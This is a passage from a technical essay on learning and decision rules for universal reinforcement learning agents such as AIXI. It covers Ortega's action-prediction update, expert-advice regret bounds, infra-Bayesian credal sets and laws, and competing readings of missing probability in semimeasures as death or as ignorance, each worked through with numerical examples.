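Ortega's argument concerns two programs that agree about how the world responds and differ only in the actions they predict. Suppose one gives action L a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, with equal weights, and the agent draws its action from the mixture. If it draws L and counts this as evidence, the weight of the first program rises to 0.8 and the chance of another L to 0.68. After a second L, the weight is 0.94. The agent becomes more likely to repeat its first random choices, though it has learned nothing about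 the world. Under Ortega's rule, the weights stay equal until an observation distinguishes the programs.

Ortega's agent chooses its next action by predicting it, as it would predict the continuation of a text, rather than by maximizing reward. It can therefore learn from demonstrations, instructions or feedback. Other people's actions reach it as observations and count as evidence. The main theorem compares the agent's actions with those the world would have supplied in the same place, such as the missing answer after a series of worked examples. A hidden coin toss decides whether the world supplies the answer or the agent must.

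The total expected relative entropy between the two is then at most r · ln(1/w(μ)), where r is the highest odds of the agent having to answer. If the world has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, each answer is definite, and the coin is fair, the expected number of wrong answers over an infinite future is at most 693. If the agent has to answer 90% of the time, the limit is nine times as high.

The proof depends heavily on the coin toss. If the world shows only the easy answers, or if the agent can tell in advance which answers it will have to give, the demonstrations may not represent the cases where it acts. Ortega also states that the theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety.

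The two positions are closer than they look, because Ortega's rule removes only some of the correlation between the agent and its world. Ortega notes that within a single program, intervening on an action and conditioning on it give the same prediction. Suppose universes A and B are replaced with one program of weight 0.9, which tosses a fair coin and has both players act on the result. All four combinations of actions are as probable as before, so the evidential agent's calculation does not change. But a reward-maximizing agent that uses Ortega's update now expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.95 if it cooperates and 0.05 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 0.52 and defecting 0.145, so this agent cooperates as well.

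AIXI's mathematics is the same whether the world is random or the agent is unsure which deterministic world it is in. For an agent that models its own actions but does not learn from them, this distinction can reverse a decision. A universal prior contains programs for both kinds of world, so how such an agent treats a copy of itself depends on which of these programs are shorter on its universal machine.

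## Beliefs and decision rules that do not assume a true hypothesis

A reflective oracle gives agents a grain of truth by enlarging the hypothesis class until it contains the agents themselves. The alternative is to stop assuming that any hypothesis is true and ask which guarantees remain. A strong guarantee remains for prediction, and it holds for every possible sequence of percepts. Guarantees for planning are harder to get and depend on what the agent's hypotheses leave unspecified.

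### Prediction with expert advice

Prediction with expert advice treats each candidate as an expert and assumes nothing about where the percepts come from. A predictor's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert on the same percepts.

Take the loss at each step to be minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the percept that occurred. Dominance holds for every candidate ρ, true or false: ξ(e) ≥ w(ρ) · ρ(e). Taking logarithms gives

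−ln ξ(e) ≤ −ln ρ(e) + ln(1/w(ρ)), for every ρ and every finite sequence e.

This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, not just on average, and does not involve the true environment. If the agent in the three-environment example takes only L, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the candidates at 0.6 by at most 0.22 nats, even if an opponent chooses the wins and losses.

A similar argument works for any loss between 0 and 1. At each step, the predictor draws an expert at random and follows it. The chance of drawing expert i is proportional to w(i) · e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is that expert's total loss so far and η is a chosen learning rate.

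1. Let W be the sum of these weights, which starts at 1. A standard inequality shows that each step multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the predictor's expected loss at that step.
2. After n steps with a total expected loss of L, W is therefore at most e^(−ηL + η²n/8).
3. W is also at least w(i) · e^(−ηLᵢ) for every expert i.
4. Hence L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/w(i))/η + ηn/8.

With N equally weighted experts and the best choice of η, the regret is at most √(n · ln N / 2). Over 10,000 steps, this bound is about 59 for two experts and 186 for a thousand.

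Without a random draw, the universal mixture's guesses are all wrong in an environment that always produces the bit to which the mixture assigns the lower probability. With a random draw and two experts, "always 0" and "always 1", one expert is right at least half the time on any sequence, so the random predictor's expected number of correct guesses is at least 4,941 in 10,000. This holds even if each bit depends on the predictor's probabilities, as long as it doesn't depend on the outcome of the draw.

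This bound doesn't by itself support long-term planning, because each expert is scored on the percepts the agent actually received, and following that expert all along might have produced different ones. An example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the last section, played against tit-for-tat with the experts "always cooperate" and "always defect". At any given step, defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating, 1 instead of 0.55 if the other player cooperates and 0.1 instead of 0 if it defects. The agent therefore soon defects almost every time, tit-for-tat does the same, and the reward falls to about 0.1 per step. The agent's regret is small because "always defect" also earns about 0.1 per step against the moves tit-for-tat actually made, even though cooperating from the start would have earned 0.55 per step.

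### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Alex Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy start from this difference between predicting and acting. They note that there are classical results for prediction when no hypothesis is true, but few for reinforcement learning. Their 2020 framework, infra-Bayesianism, is meant to solve the grain of truth problem. It grew out of Kosoy's earlier work on incomplete models, in which a hypothesis could state one property of a sequence, such as "every other bit is a 0", without describing the rest.

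In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Kosoy argues that ordinary Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because they only consider hypotheses that do. Kosoy and Appel replace the single distribution with a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions (convex means that it contains every mixture of its members). For one coin toss, this could be every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. For an agent, a hypothesis becomes a set of environments that share some regularity and may differ in every other way. Later work calls this set a law. A policy's value under a law is its lowest value in any environment the law allows, and the agent chooses the policy that maximizes this value.

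Suppose every even bit of a sequence is 0 and the odd bits follow no rule. Before seeing each bit, the agent can either guess it or pass. A correct guess earns a reward of 1, a wrong guess earns 0, and passing earns 0.6.

| Law | Worst case on even bits | Worst case on odd bits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bit can be anything | 0.6 (pass) | 0.6 (pass) | 0.6 |
| Even bits are 0, odd bits can be anything | 1 (guess 0) | 0.6 (pass) | 0.8 |
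| All bits are 0 | 1 (guess 0) | 1 (guess 0) | 1 |

Under the second law, any definite guess about an odd bit may be wrong, and even a random guess is worth only 0.5, so the agent passes.

An infra-Bayesian agent can consider all three laws at once by giving each a prior weight and maximizing the weighted average of their worst-case rewards. If it learns successfully, its long-run reward is at least the best worst-case reward achievable under any law in its class that holds. Here the third law is false, so the guarantee is 0.8. A looser law is more likely to hold but gives a weaker guarantee. The agent still needs a hypothesis that contains the truth, but that hypothesis can be as loose as the first law, which always holds.

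### Whether a Bayesian mixture misses the pattern

One could instead average over the distributions that the second law allows. Kosoy objects that any average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. In a later interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy adds that it is unclear how to average over a set with infinitely many dimensions.

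A Bayesian mixture can still learn the pattern in the even bits. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved that if the universal mixture's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, its probability for the correct even bit tends to 1, whatever the odd bits are. This doesn't follow from the expert bound, which covers the total loss on all bits, so good predictions of the odd bits could make up for bad ones of the even bits.

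1. Consider the programs that print the sequence so far and then get the next even bit wrong.
2. An algorithm can recognize the first break in the pattern, so it can cut off each program's output there. The program then describes a finite string x, including where it ends.
3. The total weight of such programs is about 2^(−K(x)). This becomes negligible next to the mixture's probability for the actual sequence, which also counts programs that go on printing.

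The same reasoning covers any pattern without exceptions that a program can check, so a rescaled Solomonoff predictor handles the simplest motivating example for infra-Bayesianism. Lattimore and colleagues prove no rate of convergence, and leave open what happens if the even bits are 0 only with some probability, such as 0.7. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* conjectures that the mixture learns this pattern too. The essay presents this as less certain for an agent that maximizes reward, because an unlikely program that predicts a large reward can affect the agent's actions.

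Narrower classes give less protection. Suppose an agent's class contains only bandits, where each observation depends only on the latest action. One action loses 1 per step and the other loses nothing. The agent takes the losing action as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the other at the first deviation. In any bandit where both actions give random observations with the same probabilities, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent loses less than 2.2 in total on average. Its regret is therefore tiny by the standard of its class, but in a world where the observations alternate forever, it loses 1 at every step.

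### Updating without abandoning the plan

Updating a credal set turns out to be harder than updating a mixture. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It considers two environments possible and has no probabilities for them:

- In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

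Before the toss, always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that comes up is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent therefore plans to say "tails" whichever side comes up.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, "tails" is worth 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads, while "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

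To fix this, the agent keeps two extra numbers for each environment: the prior probability of the branch it is in, and the expected reward from the branches it is not in. The first is 0.5 in both environments. The second is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse Heads, the same values as before the toss. Kosoy and Appel's main technical step was to replace sets of distributions with sets of these extended objects, whose updates never contradict the original plan.

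### What the agent can learn

*Performance guarantees* measures a policy's regret under a law by comparing its worst case with the best worst case any policy can achieve. Learnability has the same definition as for classes of environments, except that it uses this regret instead of the ordinary one.

Bandit laws are always learnable. Such a law limits each action to a range of distributions, and the distribution may change within that range at every step. Suppose action L wins with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and action R with probability between 0.2 and 0.9. The agent usually takes the action with the best average so far, and tries the other less and less often without ever stopping. L's long-run average is at least 0.5 however the probabilities change, and the agent stays with R only while R has done at least as well. The agent's long-run average is therefore at least 0.5, which is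 the highest average any strategy can guarantee. This argument doesn't require the averages to converge, unlike Shalizi's results on misspecified Bayesian updating.

The essay reports that Kosoy also proved learnability for laws with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever happens within the law. This condition excludes traps. An ordinary environment is a law with a single member, so a class that contains ν₁ and ν₂ is still unlearnable.

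The framework also covers environments that depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Kosoy and Appel's hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction, and in each, the agent gets unlimited reward if it ever proves the prediction wrong.

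| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. The hypothesis fits everything the agent observes because the prediction is always correct. The method fails in a version where the box is transparent and its contents depend on what the agent would do if it saw the money. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees the money and the prediction is never tested. The worst case therefore includes this mistake.

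In the interview, Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism as a possible way to avoid reflective oracles, which require all agents to share the same oracle. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the other player's policy unspecified. In a zero-sum game with known payoffs, this is enough to secure the best payoff the agent can guarantee. In matching pennies, for example, that payoff is 1/2 if the agent can toss a coin whose outcome the other player cannot predict. For other games, Kosoy describes the expected results as open problems.

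### Caution, good luck and the choice of laws

Planning for the worst case can make an agent miss good options. Suppose it gives weight p to a law under which R always gives a reward of 1, and the rest to a law that doesn't constrain R's reward. L gives 0.6 under both. R's worst-case value is then p, so the agent takes it only if p is above 0.6. A Bayesian who valued the unknown R at 0.5 on average would take it for any p above 0.2. Diffractor and Vanessa defend the rule by pointing out that provable guarantees are lower bounds on reward, and that an agent without an adversary will do better than its worst case. This explains why the rule is useful for proofs, but it doesn't show that the rule chooses well when there is no adversary.

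The guarantee can also become too weak when things go well. In the example with bits, suppose the odd bits all happen to be 1 and the agent has started to guess them correctly. It could then guess wrongly on 40% of the even bits and still average the guaranteed 0.8. *Performance guarantees* gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things happen that none of its laws explain, the agent could touch the stove again and still meet the guarantee.

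Adding the law "even bits are 0 and odd bits are 1" would raise the guarantee to 1 and rule out the wrong guesses. An approximate law can be enough. The essay considers a sequence with a 1 at every step whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by any square greater than 1. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each 1 in the sequence and can also waste an amount c per step on a pointless action. About 61% of steps are square-free. No law with finitely many states describes them exactly, but the law "steps divisible by 4 or 9 have a 0" is true and allows a 1 on only 67% of steps. An agent that has learned this law can't lose more than 0.67 per step in the long run, so it can't keep wasting c if c is above 0.06. It could still keep wasting a smaller amount.

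A reply published with the essay argues that natural learning algorithms would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. Even if that is true of those algorithms, the guarantee still allows touching the stove. The essay also considers adding laws of the form "everything unrelated to the stove costs at most x on average", but finds that they fail because each must specify an averaging period. A fixed period can be too short for a world whose good and bad stretches keep getting longer, and a period that grows with the agent's patience can make the class unlearnable.

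The prior over laws also matters. In another of the essay's examples, the observations spell out Morse code messages that promise a long reward if the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its reward until a certain step. Every promise is false, and each is followed by a new message that gives a later step. If the prior favours laws under which such messages are true, the agent can obey them for a large part of its life. An ordinary Bayesian agent has the same weakness. The essay calls the current general guarantees "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory.

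### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

AIXI's mixture already contains something like a credal set, because some of its candidates are semimeasures. A semimeasure's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the theory needs an interpretation of the missing probability.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the probability missing from a semimeasure as the probability that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action. They prove that, for a value-maximizing agent, death is equivalent to entering a state with reward 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance*, propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The semimeasure then represents the credal set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability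 as the semimeasure does.

Suppose the agent has one step left. Under its hypothesis, a risky action gives reward 1 with probability 0.5 and reward 0 with probability 0.3, so the probabilities sum to 0.8. A safe action gives reward 0.6 for certain.

- If the missing 0.2 is a chance of death, the risky action is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5.
- If it is ignorance, the chance of reward 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and the worst case is also 0.5.
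- If the agent rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the risky action is worth 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the worst case with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging with probabilities that do not add up to 1. It starts from the lowest possible reward and, for each small increase above that, adds the increase times the probability assigned to rewards at least that high. Missing probability never counts towards an increase. Here the integral is 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

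The two readings come apart if we subtract 1 from every reward, which normally makes no difference to a decision.

| Meaning of the missing 0.2 | Risky action, rewards 0 to 1 | Safe action | Risky action, rewards −1 to 0 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.5 | **0.6** | **−0.3** | −0.4 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.5 | **0.6** | −0.5 | **−0.4** |
| Rescaled away | **0.625** | 0.6 | **−0.375** | −0.4 |

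Under the death reading, the agent switches to the risky action when the rewards are shifted down, because death is then as good as the best reward. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids death when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it when they lie between −1 and 0. Under the ignorance reading, the worst case shifts with the rewards, so the agent's decision stays the same.

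If the value of a history that ends is the discounted sum of the rewards collected before it ended, the death reading gives the corrected value function from the first section. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives the same function when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation is then a reward of 0 at every later step.

The death and ignorance readings favor different actions in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, where the possible rewards are 1 and 2. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time, with probability 1/2, the percepts stop before the reward arrives. With a discount weight of 2^(−t) at step t, always taking action 1 has value 1 under both readings. Always taking action 2 has value 2/3 under the death reading and 4/3 under the ignorance reading, because the latter assumes that even the worst continuation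 gives a reward of 1 per step.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual path tends to 0, however dangerous the world is. Suppose one candidate's predictions sum to 0.8 at every step, and another makes the same predictions rescaled to sum to 1. After 20 percepts, the first candidate's weight relative to the second's is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, times its starting value. This shift is unreliable as a judgement about danger, because only agents that have survived can make it, but it is a sensible penalty for a predictor that often gives no prediction.

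The theorem about even bits also supports reading missing probability as ignorance rather than death. Without rescaling, the universal mixture's probability for the correct even bit may not tend to 1. The same proof shows that its probability for the wrong bit still tends to 0, so the shortfall is missing probability. If missing probability meant death, the agent would keep expecting to die in the middle of an obvious pattern.

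Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst. Rescaling is an alternative, but it makes the agent in the table take the risky action, and no way of redistributing the missing probability seems uniquely correct. The ignorance reading does have a computational advantage, since for suitable utility functions a program can approximate the resulting values from below. This is not generally possible under the death reading if rewards can be negative.

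### Mixtures as pools of false predictors

An agent may not need a new kind of belief. Wyeth and Hutter describe a view on which the mixture is a practical way to combine predictors without assuming that any of them is true. The expert bound supports this view because it holds on every sequence. On this view, the posterior weights measure how well each predictor has performed, not the probability that it is true.

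This also suggests that the designer can add a combination of candidates as another candidate. Otherwise the posterior may settle on the closest single candidate, as in Berk's theorem, even when a combination would predict better. If L pays with probability 0.55 and all the original candidates are wrong, adding Laplace's rule with a weight of 0.01 keeps the mixture's total loss at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, above that rule's.

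For planning, the defence covers only predictions that the agent gets to check. After a long history of L, the mixture values R at 0.375. This value averages two forecasts about R that the agent has never tested, weighted entirely by the prior. Even if R would give a reward of 0.9 at every step, the mixture violates no bound. Planning for the worst case over ν₁ and ν₂ doesn't help, because it values R at 0 and also chooses L. An agent whose class contains only bandit laws would try R and find the reward of 0.9, but this is safe only if the true environment is not ν₂, which no bandit law describes.
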